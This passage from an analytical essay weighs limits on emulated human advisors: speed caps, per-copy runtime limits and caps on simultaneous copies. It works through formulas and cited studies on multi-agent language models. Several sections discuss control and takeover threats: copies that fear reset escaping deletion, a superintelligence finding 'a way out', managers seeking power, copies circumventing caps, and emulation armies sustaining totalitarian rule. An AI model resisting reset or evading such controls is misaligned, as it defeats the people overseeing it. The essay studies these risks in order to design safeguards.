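Suppose a review takes Ruiz 40 hours of thought, after which the agency's engineers spend 10 hours checking it. Thinking is 40 of the 50 hours, so p = 0.8. At s = 100, the speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, because the thinking takes only 24 minutes but the checking still takes 10 hours. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the whole job only five times faster. Capping s at 10 would still allow a speedup of about 3.6.

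The loss from a cap therefore varies a great deal from task to task. The shares in this table are guesses, chosen to show the range:

| Task | Thinking share (p) | Speedup at s = 100 | Ten full days of work become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing a virus and testing an air filter against it | 0.2 | 1.25 | 8 days |
| Reviewing a plan, with people checking the result | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.1 days |
| Reviewing a plan from documents alone | 0.99 | 50 | 4.8 hours |
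| Proving a theorem | 1 | 100 | 2.4 hours |

Capping an advisor at human thinking speed would barely slow laboratory research, but it would greatly slow mathematics. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks most important problems are like laboratory research. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age, because the answer requires experiments on living things, and a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

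Yudkowsky agrees about particle physics and about astronomy, where limited telescope time might still hold astronomers back if they all became twice as fast. But he notes that scientists in those fields schedule every minute on their instruments, while most other laboratories close at night so that people can sleep. If equipment were the main obstacle there, those laboratories would run it around the clock. This suggests that p is fairly high across much of science, though a laboratory may also close at night because it lacks staff for another shift.

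The share can also change. If thinking became very fast, people would have more reason to build faster instruments, and a fast thinker could get more out of the data it already had. Amdahl's law with a fixed p may therefore underestimate what an uncapped advisor could do over several years.

People can raise p more quickly by removing themselves from the process. In the 50-hour review, the engineers' checking takes almost all the remaining time at s = 100. Gwern similarly argues that as software gets faster, the people working with it account for a share of the total time that approaches 100%, and competition pushes firms to replace them. An agency that skipped the check would have its review in 24 minutes, but nobody would have read it. At s = 1, the check adds only a quarter to the thinking time, so the agency would be much less tempted to drop it.

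### A slowed player in StarCraft II

There is little experimental evidence on how slowing a mind affects its performance. In *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, Leong (2024) ran an early test with the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo and StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other. Software turned the state of the game into text, and the model wrote an assessment and a list of actions. Each response took about six seconds. Leong added further delays without changing the model, and the game continued while the model waited.

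The opponent was the game's built-in player at its easiest setting. Leong ran ten games at each delay:

| Added delay | Approximate time per response | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 100% | 12 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| 200% | 18 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| 300% | 25 seconds | 7 of 10 |
| 400% | 31 seconds | 2 of 10 |
| 500% | 37 seconds | 0 of 10 |

According to Leong, the model kept making sensible decisions in the games it lost, but the enemy had already destroyed the base by the time it ordered new troops.

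With only ten games per setting, the drop from ten wins to seven could be chance, but the drop to zero clearly isn't. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a very old model. More seriously, one commenter on the post pointed out that the model had never learned to play slowly. A player who knew it would be slow could build automatic defences and concentrate on its economy. The test may therefore make slowed AIs look weaker, and so safer, than they are. Leong replied that future models might work out such a strategy for themselves, which supports the commenter's worry.

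Leong hopes that slow hardware would give weaker minds time to supervise a stronger one. He doesn't claim it would be enough to control a superintelligence, which could still find a way out if it had long enough. In an earlier post, *Slowed ASI*, he treats total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and the number of agents, so reducing speed can offset an increase in quality. Ruiz finds this formula too simple. It treats a hundred copies at normal speed as equal to one copy at s = 100, although the fast copy reaches a hundred times the serial depth.

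The test has limited relevance to an advisor that only answers questions. In StarCraft, a good decision becomes a bad one if it arrives thirty seconds late, because the battle has changed. The plans for a laboratory stay the same while Ruiz reads them, and a correct warning about the air filters is as useful on Friday as on Monday if nobody starts building before then. The delays also made the model slower than its opponent, whereas the cap doesn't make Ruiz slower than the people around her.

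### When waiting is expensive

For considered advice, the main drawback of the cap is that the agency has to wait longer. If construction will take three years, a week-long safety review adds little delay, and the agency can start the review early.

In an emergency, holding the advisor to human speed can sacrifice useful thinking time. Suppose a technician reports a possible leak and the agency has one hour to decide whether to seal the building. A copy of Ruiz has one hour to think at s = 1 and 100 hours at s = 100, enough to trace every air duct and consider what each person in the building may have touched. Forty copies at human speed could divide up some of this work, but not the steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. The agency can reduce this loss by having a copy write plans for likely accidents in advance, though not for an accident that nobody thought of.

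The agency could also lift the cap in an emergency, but that would loosen its control over the copies just when people had the least time to check them. Nobody can read 100 hours of reasoning in an hour, so the agency would have to act on the conclusion alone.

Proposals to run trusted experts fast during the most dangerous period of AI development are based on the assumption that events will move too quickly for people at normal speed, so a strict cap removes much of their appeal. The loss depends on the kind of emulation. If brain emulations can reach only about five times human speed, the estimate in the LessWrong memo, then the cap prevents a speedup of about 2.8 times on a task with p = 0.8. Learned imitators might produce a year's worth of someone's work in minutes, so holding them to human speed would lose far more speed.

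## What does a limit on each copy's running time prevent, and what does it cost?

A copy of Ruiz running at human speed can still run for ten years, and most people change somewhat over ten years in one job. A limit on serial runtime (τ) addresses this. The operator stops each copy when it finishes its job or has had τ of subjective time, keeps its written answer, and starts the next job from the snapshot. Anything the last copy learned or decided is lost unless it wrote it down.

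The limit has to be measured in subjective time, because one calendar week would give a copy at s = 100 almost two years of thinking. Measuring subjective time also means that a copy loses none of its allowance while the agency pauses it to wait for an engineer's reply. The copy should also know its deadline so that it can plan its work. Ruiz might start by rereading the literature on air filtration if she had a month, but would go straight to the most dangerous rooms if she had one day. If nobody had told her about the one-day limit, the program might stop before she had written anything useful.

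### Keeping the values of the snapshot

The limit is mainly meant to prevent value drift, a change in an emulation's aims or judgement as it runs on from the snapshot. Operators can test a snapshot as much as they like, but they will learn much less about a Ruiz who has spent six years alone with laboratory plans than about one who has just started work.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how operators might produce copies with trusted motives. They would put copies of a saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly. Every later copy would start with the loyalties that the tests had found. The copies would consent to deletion after a limited time, before different experiences could give them different values. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations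 whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Shulman expects short runs partly for safety and partly because he thinks they would be profitable. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. An operator could save an emulation at its best moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy before it got tired. He guesses that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. In a competitive market, groups that accepted deletion would then outbid emulations that wanted to go on living. A runtime limit may therefore have no downside for the health agency when it asks quick questions.

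But the same stability would make a large group of copies more powerful. Shulman imagines a government using billions of copies of one saved state as its army, bureaucracy and police, and replacing each copy after a short period of work so that none of them drifts. The government could assign one copy to watch each of its other residents. He points out that this force could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but it could also maintain a permanent totalitarian state. Human police officers sometimes lose faith in a regime after serving it for years, but a copy that the state resets every evening would not serve long enough for that to happen.

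A runtime limit preserves whatever values are in the snapshot, including bad ones. It also prevents changes that most people would welcome. A copy of Ruiz that runs for only one day might never notice that the agency is hiding accidents, even if Ruiz would have slowly realised it given more time.

### Twenty years or one hour

In *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, David proposes switching off every copy after twenty subjective years. He would also keep most of the population less than one year past the snapshot, so that a young copy can monitor each older one. He calls these rules "somewhat costly" but expects a collective that follows them to remain very powerful.

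The second rule is much stricter than the first. Suppose every copy runs for at least a year and a fraction f of them continue to the full twenty. If operators start the same number of copies each year, then for every copy in its first year there are 19f older ones. The young copies are in the majority only if:

19f < 1, so f < 1/19, or about 5%

At least eighteen in every nineteen copies would therefore have to stop after their first year. David supports his claim about power by citing billions of smart people "working for twenty years each", but under his own rule only a small minority could work that long. The average run would last less than two years. Billions of copies would still do a lot of work in that time, so his conclusion holds.

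At s = 100, a copy lives through its twenty years in 73 calendar days and finishes its first year in less than four. The young supervisors would need to run equally fast to keep up. They would have the original's values but up to twenty years less experience than the copies they were watching. An older copy would know how to persuade a younger one, because it was once almost exactly that person. Such supervision probably works best against changes that a newcomer would find obviously strange, and less well against slow changes backed by good arguments.

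Twenty years is about 175,000 times as long as Shulman's hour. Nobody can say where in that range value drift becomes serious, because nobody has ever run a human emulation. A twenty-year limit seems generous, since many people change their religion, politics or ambitions in less time, even with friends and family around them.

### Ten minutes and a thousand days

A short run also keeps the emulation within the length of time for which developers have checked it. This matters for a brain emulation because the brain changes that scientists understand least are the slow ones, which take hours or weeks. If developers have compared the emulation with Ruiz over one week, they have some reason to trust it for a week.

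The case of a learned imitator is less clear. Suppose an imitator can answer any question as an average person would after thinking for ten minutes. The operator can raise the ten-minute setting without limit, and the computation required rises in proportion. If the operator sets it to 1,000 days, the answer may be what a person would have said after thinking that long, or the imitator may have stopped resembling a person somewhere along the way.

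Someone who thinks for ten minutes reads the question, remembers what they know and tries an idea or two. Over 1,000 days they may learn a new field, despair of the whole problem, or start again with a different method. An imitator trained only on short thinking would have no examples of these states of mind, so its imitation of them would be unreliable. Similarly, suppose a program estimates cubes by averaging nearby examples, and has seen only the cubes of numbers from 0 to 10. Its estimate for the cube of 20 will be at most 1,000, when the right answer is 8,000.

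Some skills don't fail this way. A program that has properly learned to multiply small numbers can also multiply large ones, because it only has to repeat the same steps more often. An imitator might work like this if it contained something similar to a simulated brain and advanced it one small step at a time. If ten minutes took 100,000 steps, 1,000 days would take about 14 billion steps of the same kind.

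Training data may also cover more than ten-minute answers, since developers would train such an imitator mostly on ordinary text, including scientific papers that took a year of thought. This helps, but a finished paper seldom records the months of failed attempts behind it, so the data would contain the results of long thinking more often than the thinking itself.

The disagreement is about whether 1,000 days of human thought involve anything different in kind from the first ten minutes. If they don't, long runs should be about as faithful as short ones, and operators lose little by splitting the work up. If they do, long thinking is harder both to imitate and to replace with short runs, so a runtime limit is most necessary for fidelity in the cases where operators lose the most by imposing it.

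### A guarantee that weakens with time

Errors can also build on one another. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, summarise a result that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε per step, as long as it stays in situations that the person would have been in. One mistake can take it somewhere the person would never have gone, and there it may get every later step wrong. In a run of T steps it has T chances to make that first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps, so the total error can reach:

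T × ε × T = T²ε

If ε is one in a million, the error bound is 0.01 wrong steps for a run of 100 steps and 100 wrong steps for a run of 10,000, so a run 100 times longer has a bound 10,000 times larger. Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that reduces T² to T when the imitator can more or less recover from its mistakes.

These results apply when the whole environment restarts after each run. A reset restores Ruiz's snapshot but leaves the rest of the world as it is. If a copy has sent the engineers a bad instruction, they still have it after the reset.

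Cohen and colleagues therefore study an imitator in a world that never restarts. The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the person it imitates, the "demonstrator", and weights each by how well it has predicted that person's choices. It uses only the models with high enough weights, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives Ruiz a 70% chance of approving a filter and a 30% chance of rejecting it, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator approves with probability 60% and rejects with probability 30%. In the remaining 10% of cases, it asks Ruiz.

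The method was tested on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There were about half a million possible models of the agent. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run. No client left in any of the twenty runs. The method worked as intended, though the example is tiny and the real agent was certain to be on the list of models.

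The theorem that matters most for an advisor is about bad events. Let p be the chance that some disaster happens within t steps if the real person makes every decision. The chance that it happens under the imitator, while the true model of the person stays among those that the imitator takes seriously, is at most:

t²C / (ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3)))³, where z = t²C / (27p)

Here C = A × (24/w + 12) / α³, where A is the number of possible actions, w is the true model's starting weight, and α controls how many models the imitator considers. A smaller α means it considers more models. The probability that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α/w.

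The bound shrinks as p does, so something the person would almost never do remains unlikely under the imitator. The imitator's errors, cubed and added up over an endless run, come to a finite total, so it gets better at individual steps. But the t² still makes the guarantee weaker as the run gets longer. A related theorem limits how far the whole course of events can depart from what would have happened under the real person. That limit grows roughly as t^(2/3), so it is about 100 times larger for a run 1,000 times longer.

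The theorem's bound is too weak to help anyone choose a runtime. In a very easy case, with two possible actions, w = 1/2 and α = 1/20, the bound for even a single step falls below 100%, and so rules something out, only if p is below about 10⁻⁴³. For 1,000 steps, p would have to be below about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁴. Nobody could know that Ruiz was that unlikely to do something. A weak upper bound doesn't show that long runs are dangerous, and better mathematics might improve it, though Cohen and colleagues say they do not know whether this is possible.

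The theorem also depends on assumptions that an emulated advisor may not meet. The true model of the person must be on the list, which the paper describes as often unrealistic. Someone has to choose α well without knowing w. An action must have the same effects whether the person or the imitator chose it, but the agency's engineers might treat advice differently if they knew it came from a program. The real person also has to be available for questions, which is impossible if scanning her brain killed her.

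Runtime limits also work poorly with this method, because the imitator becomes more accurate by remembering the person's answers, and a full reset after every job would delete them. Operators could keep the answers and reset everything else, but then the next copy would start from a slightly different state.

### What a copy can't do before the reset

A short-lived copy has to spend part of its life finding out what the job is. If c is the subjective time it needs for this, the formula for labour becomes:

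useful labour = N × s × T × (1 − c/τ)

Suppose Ruiz needs 12 hours to read the plans of the laboratory before she can say anything worth hearing:

| Runtime (τ) | Hours left for the review | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0 | 0% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 25% |
| 40 hours | 28 | 70% |
| 400 hours | 388 | 97% |

With a 16-hour limit, three-quarters of the 100,000 subjective weeks in the unlimited example would go on reading the same drawings again and again.

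Shulman's partial solution is to take a new snapshot once the emulation has absorbed the information and start all the short runs from it. Ruiz reads the plans once, and fifty copies start out having just read them, so each can spend its whole run on its own part of the building. For a job with a lot of background material, this removes most of the loss, and the emulation in the new snapshot is only 12 hours older than the one in the tested snapshot.

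Expertise that takes years to acquire is harder to replace. If a new family of viruses appears after the snapshot, a Ruiz with a one-week limit can read about it but can't become a specialist in it. Her other knowledge also goes out of date. Ten calendar years after the snapshot, she would start every job ten years behind, and catching up would take a growing part of each run.

The agency could let her study for longer and save the result, but that brings back the drift that the limit was supposed to prevent. Suppose it saves a new snapshot every month and starts the next month from it. No copy ever runs for more than a month, yet after five subjective years, the latest snapshot has had as much time to drift as a single copy that ran for five years. The limit therefore has to count all the running time since the original snapshot. It would be safer to train each specialist separately, starting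 from the original snapshot. A copy of Ruiz that had studied the new viruses for six months would then be the starting point for short runs on that subject, but never for further training.

Some kinds of thinking also need a long stretch of time. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* uses "slow judgment" for a judgement that takes a long time because the person has to reason step by step, think about their own reasoning, run experiments or talk to experts. The agency can pause a copy during an experiment or while an expert writes a reply, so waiting need not use up its running time. But a copy needs subjective time to follow a long argument, and more to notice that it has been asking the wrong question. Ruiz might find a cracked seal in an hour but take months to suspect that the whole design relies on a mistaken idea of how the virus spreads. Running a thousand copies for an hour each may produce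 many reports about seals and none about that idea, unless a chain of short runs can reproduce the longer line of thought.

### Does a reset kill someone?

If an emulation is conscious, stopping it and returning to the snapshot may kill it. A copy that has run for a week has had thoughts that nobody else has had, and after the reset nobody remembers them. A shorter limit also means more resets. A thousand copies at s = 100 live through 100,000 subjective years in one calendar year. That would involve at least 5,000 endings with David's twenty-year limit and about 877 million with a one-hour limit.

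Whether each of these is a death depends partly on what survival requires. Shulman notes that many people who have thought about it agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters is psychological connection, such as memories and intentions carried forward in overlapping chains, and that being the same individual does not matter in itself. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies.

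As Shulman says, that question concerns a successor who remembers everything. A reset copy has no such successor, since the next copy is more like a twin who shares its past up to the snapshot. On a view like Parfit's, the reset copy loses roughly the time since the snapshot, and Shulman mentions a comparison with waking up after a night of carousing with no memory of it. The comparison works for a copy that has run for an evening, but it is much less comforting for one that has lived for nineteen years and made friends, because most of what it cares about may date from after the snapshot.

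The other reply is that the person being copied could consent. Someone may value a cause more than their own survival, and Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies could carry on her life's projects. The real Ruiz could agree to the resets before the scan, and every copy would then wake up remembering that she had agreed, and presumably still agreeing.

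But the copy that faces the reset is a week older than the one that agreed, and it may have changed its mind. If its consent counts, it must be able to refuse, and then τ is no longer a firm limit. Shulman also expects operators to use psychological methods to make copies more willing to accept deletion. Consent counts for less when a copy has been trained to give it, though operators could avoid that problem by choosing people who already accept deletion. Operators could also archive each copy instead of deleting it, so that they could wake it later. For brain emulations, each archived copy may take a petabyte or more of storage.

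A copy's attitude to being reset also affects safety. Shulman expects emulations that care about their own survival to prefer escape to deletion, so a time limit gives copies that fear being reset a motive to evade it. A copy that accepts being reset doesn't have this motive, but it may also place little value on individual lives. Shulman describes a war in which retaliation would destroy 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for a nation of self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism might regard it as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions.

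## How many copies turn an advisor into an organisation?

The health agency could obey a speed cap and a runtime limit and still start a thousand copies of Ruiz at once. How much it would lose from a limit on the number of copies (N) depends on what it wants them for. It could ask them all the same question and compare the answers, but ten copies give nearly all the benefit of extra opinions. It could divide a large job among them, which may keep thousands busy. It could also have some copies check what others have written, which takes an extra copy or two for each piece of work.

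Since the limit applies only to simultaneous copies, the agency could collect ten opinions even with N = 1 by resetting Ruiz after each answer and asking again. A cap therefore only delays the agency when it wants separate opinions.

### Ten opinions from one person

Suppose the agency asks each copy how likely an air filter is to fail within ten years, then averages the estimates. Over many such questions, let each copy's errors average zero and have variance σ², which measures their spread. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

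The variance of the sum of N errors contains N terms of σ², one for each copy, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. Averaging divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Adding copies shrinks (1 − ρ)/N towards zero, but ρσ² stays however many there are. With ρ = 0.5:

| Copies (N) | Variance of the average | Share of the possible reduction | Typical error, compared with one copy |
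|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ² | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.75σ² | 50% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.55σ² | 90% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.505σ² | 99% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 0.50σ² | 100% | 71% |

Ten copies give 90% of the reduction in variance that an unlimited number would give. That share is 1 − 1/N for every value of ρ below 1, so the agency doesn't need to know ρ to see that ten is nearly enough. The correlation ρ affects the total possible gain. At ρ = 0.5, even unlimited copies of Ruiz would make the typical error only 29% smaller.

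The correlation comes from what the copies have in common. One can treat each error as the sum of a part shared by all copies and a part specific to each copy. Then ρ is the shared part's fraction of the variance, and averaging reduces only the rest. If Ruiz's old supervisor taught her to trust one make of filter too much, every copy trusts it too much, and if she never studied how ducts corrode, none of the copies has either. The copies differ in smaller ways, such as which drawing they look at first or which past accident comes to mind.

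The copies may not differ at all. A program with no randomness would give the same answer every time the agency loaded the snapshot and supplied the same documents, so ρ would be 1 and a second copy would add nothing. The agency would have to create differences, for instance by shuffling the documents or telling one copy to assume that a fire has already started.

### What happens when language models vote

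Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the number of unrelated opinions that would be equally accurate:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, no number of Ruizes is worth more than two unrelated experts of her quality.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for copies of a small language model. Ten copies bet on which of two answers to a question was true, with 50 questions in each trial. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the researchers raised the number of copies from five to forty, and a single copy scored 70%. Copies that answered separately had nearly the same correlation, so seeing each other's bets was not its main cause.

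It is hard to say whether Ruiz's figure would be higher or lower. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the models fail together unusually often. Part of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a training step that pushes a model towards the answers people like best. In one family of models it raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80. A learned imitator built on such a model might inherit this extra correlation, but a brain emulation wouldn't. But copies from one snapshot share a whole life history, which could raise the figure.

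In the same experiments, giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Mixing two model families did slightly better. The health agency could do the equivalent by emulating a second microbiologist, whom it would also have to trust. Suppose two copies of the same person have ρ = 0.5 and copies of two different people have ρ = 0.2. Five copies of each person then give a variance of 0.40σ², whereas copies of Ruiz alone could not get below 0.50σ², however many there were.

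Discussion before a vote can remove the variety that makes extra opinions useful. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of up to 30 language models. The Ringelmann effect is an old finding that people each contribute less in larger groups. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 copies that read one another's answers produced about as much variety as 1.8 independent copies. When each copy reconsidered only its own answer, the team produced about as much variety as 6 independent copies.

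These numbers measure how much the answers varied, and answers also vary little when a team agrees on the right one. Accuracy differed by less than five percentage points between copies that debated and copies that worked alone. Debate used far more computation, so the agency would do better to collect an estimate from each copy of Ruiz before letting any of them talk.

### Dividing a large job

For work that divides into parts, a common approximation is that N workers achieve N^λ times as much as one. The parallelization exponent λ is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if extra workers add nothing. Each doubling of the workforce multiplies output by 2^λ, which is 1.32 at λ = 0.4 and 1.62 at λ = 0.7. The table gives the number of perfectly coordinated workers that would achieve the same:

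| Copies (N) | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 15 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 15,849 | 1,000,000 |

These values of λ are only illustrations. Checking every valve in a building might be close to λ = 1, since nobody needs to know what the others found, while working out a new theory of how a virus spreads might be far below 0.4. A cap of 50 copies instead of 1,000 cuts output by about 70% at λ = 0.4, 88% at λ = 0.7 and 95% at λ = 1. The cap therefore reduces output most on work that is easy to divide, which is often routine work that the agency would have little reason to fear.

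The formula has the odd consequence that enough workers could finish any task in any length of time. The economist Phil Trammell rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI (Trammell 2026). Trammell imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Doubling a factory's staff and machines at least doubles the number of robots it makes, but doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, because two teams may make the same one.

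Trammell therefore adds a ceiling. Useful research effort is the smaller of the number of researchers and the number that existing methods can keep busy. He calls those methods parallelization technology. A good simulator of the factory floor would raise the ceiling by letting engineers test many changes at once. If the laboratory review has only 200 parts that different people can examine separately, a cap of 500 copies would not reduce the useful work done for the agency, but a cap of 50 would reduce it a great deal. Trammell gives no figure for the ceiling in any real field, and says that researchers have barely studied the question.

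He expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and share notes without years of training, and they won't leave to found a rival company. Copies of Ruiz would have similar advantages. Each would understand the others' abbreviations and know which of their habits to distrust.

The drawback is that the copies would also have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers will eventually solve this for AI by training instances to think differently from one another, perhaps more so than people do. Developers couldn't do this to an emulation and keep it faithful to the original person.

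*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gives a small example of similar minds duplicating work. Two AI agents were improving the same piece of software and sharing notes to coordinate, but within 13 minutes they had each written the same two features. The first time, both chose the same next step before either could see the other's work. The second time, one agent had posted a note claiming the task, but this could help only if the other read that note in time. Copies of Ruiz would read notes too, but when fifty of them use the same plans to decide what to do next, many will choose the same task, so someone has to assign the work.

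### Which jobs are worth dividing?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the best controlled comparison of teams and single agents, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of language model, task and team structure, with teams of up to four agents, and gave both teams and single agents the same total computation.

Teams did best on financial analysis. One agent read news and regulations, another read company filings, a third studied operations, and a coordinator combined the results. This raised the average score by 81%, from 0.35 to 0.63. They did worst at planning in the video game Minecraft, where every team arrangement scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. To make one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe to one member and the inventory to another, although every member could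 already see both. It then used up its effort on messages. Across all the tasks, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents on average, and the number of agents did not by itself significantly predict success.

Because the total computation was fixed, each team member had less to work with. Each extra copy of Ruiz would be a whole mind, so the copies should do better than these teams did. The contrast between finance and Minecraft probably still applies to them, because steps that depend on one another are as hard to divide among people as among programs.

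Other experiments increase total computation as they add agents, with mixed results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one by 21% on a programming problem but brought no gain in research on training a small language model. Progress slowed as the agents' sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. On one task, a team that periodically cleared its memory finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. The benefits of resets may therefore sometimes offset part of the harm they do.

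*ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own robot, and adding more pairs of agent and robot greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way to do a task. The gain depended on having more robots as well as more agents. A hundred copies of Ruiz sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Much larger teams exist, at least for software. In Willison (2026), the developer Wilson Lin describes FastRender, a web browser that thousands of agents built in parallel. So a large program can keep thousands of agents busy, but we can't tell from the finished browser how much more a thousand of them achieved than a hundred would have.

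### When copies manage copies

In the comments on his 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested placing the many imitations in a flexible management hierarchy. Some would manage others, decide how much computing power each got, and change who reported to whom as the work changed. He thought this might be better than a fixed tree, in which every worker passes pieces of a problem to helpers below in the same way each time.

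Managers address the problem of fifty Ruizes choosing the same next step. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) offers some evidence that this helps, from AI agents that write fast programs for graphics chips. Agents that shared their findings and had specialised roles wrote programs that ran in 2% to 28% less time than those of agents working separately, and 1% to 34% less time than those of agents that shared findings but had no roles. The size of the benefit varied a lot between tasks.

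A faithful copy can manage a team only as well as the original can. Ruiz may have run a laboratory of twelve people, but nobody has run one staffed by a thousand copies of herself, and she might be bad at it. A learned imitator has another problem, which Cohen noticed in a different scheme. If the real person always appears in the training data as the manager, the imitator never gets more practice at junior jobs, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager to read.

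A hierarchy also gives some copies power over the others. One commenter asked Cohen whether an imitated manager might develop ambitions to take over the world. He replied that the question is whether the real people would do so in the same position, and that he was not very worried if they were well adjusted. His answer depends heavily on how a microbiologist would behave as the head of an organisation larger than any she has led.

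### Checking, and the copies a cap removes

Copies can check each other's work, though only for some kinds of mistake. Suppose the plans contain 100 flaws and Ruiz misses 20 of them. Ten are blind spots that she would never notice. She could notice the other 90, but overlooks one in nine of them on any single reading. If a second copy reads the plans independently, the expected number of missed flaws is:

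10 + 90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11

A third copy reduces this to just over 10, but adding more copies, even up to a thousand, can't reduce it further. To get below that, the agency needs someone other than Ruiz.

Every report needs one or two checkers, and they count towards the cap on copies. Under a cap of 50, pairing each worker with a checker leaves 25 workers. At λ = 0.7 they achieve as much as about 9.5 perfectly coordinated people, compared with 15 if all 50 copies had worked, so checking reduces the agency's output by 38%. The tighter the cap, the more tempted the agency will be to save copies by skipping the checks.

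With N = 1, a fresh copy can check a finished report after the first copy has stopped, but no copy can watch another while it works. David's plan to have young copies supervise older ones, for example, needs at least two running at once. A strict cap on copies therefore removes a safeguard against value drift. The agency would have to use human supervisors instead, and they can keep up only if the copy runs slowly.

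The agency could leave checkers out of the count, but a checker is the same program as a worker, given different instructions. An exemption would be safer if checkers could only mark passages as doubtful and send them to a person.

Some evidence suggests that central checking helps teams of language models. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, but only about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed them. The effect on finished work was much smaller, with teams failing only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between teams, the spread of errors no longer significantly predicted success.

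### Is there a number that separates a panel from a superintelligence?

A panel starts to become an organisation when its members can use one another's results. No value of N could mark the boundary by itself, because what a thousand copies can do depends on whether they work together. If they answer one question separately, they are worth two unrelated experts at ρ = 0.5. When they instead divide a job at λ = 0.7, they do the work of 126 people, and at s = 100 they do in a week what those 126 people would do in about two years.

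Counting the connections between copies doesn't show when they become an organisation. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs, but a hierarchy in which everyone except the head has one manager needs only 999 links and may well work better. More communication can also make a group weaker. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the amount of text that teams had to process grew with the square of their size, while performance rose at first and then fell. One model's accuracy at logical reasoning was 27% lower with eight agents than with one.

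There is also no sign so far of a sudden jump. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested one, two, four and eight AI research agents for up to 72 hours and found smooth gains that diminished as either the number of agents or the time increased. Eight agents make a very small organisation, however, and a jump could still occur at a size nobody has tested.

Guesses about how many copies would be dangerous vary widely. Cohen was fairly sure that 7 billion imitators would be enough to control the world, since each could watch one person, and he thought that further discussion might convince him that 1,000 would be enough. He also wondered whether ten could earn the money to pay for a rapidly growing number of copies. If so, a cap of ten would be useful only if the copies could not get around it.

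Bostrom's definition of "collective superintelligence" also requires breadth. A thousand copies of Ruiz would make a remarkable institute of laboratory safety, but they would know little about law, finance or rocket engines. Adding copies of lawyers, bankers and engineers would fill these gaps and reduce shared blind spots. This would make the panel's advice more reliable, but it would also bring the group closer to a collective superintelligence.

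A rule could limit how many copies may read one another's work and limit the number of separate copies much less strictly. The agency might run 1,000 Ruizes in 100 isolated teams of ten, each able to do the work of about five perfectly coordinated workers at λ = 0.7. It would keep nearly all the benefit of extra opinions, and each team would have room for a few checkers. To combine the teams' findings, agency staff would have to read the reports and decide what to pass on, which would be slow but would keep people in control of what the whole group knew. The rule would achieve much less if the agency gave all 100 reports to a fresh copy and asked it to continue, because that copy would connect the teams' work even though no two teams had communicated.

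## Can a chain of short queries rebuild the long thinking that was forbidden?

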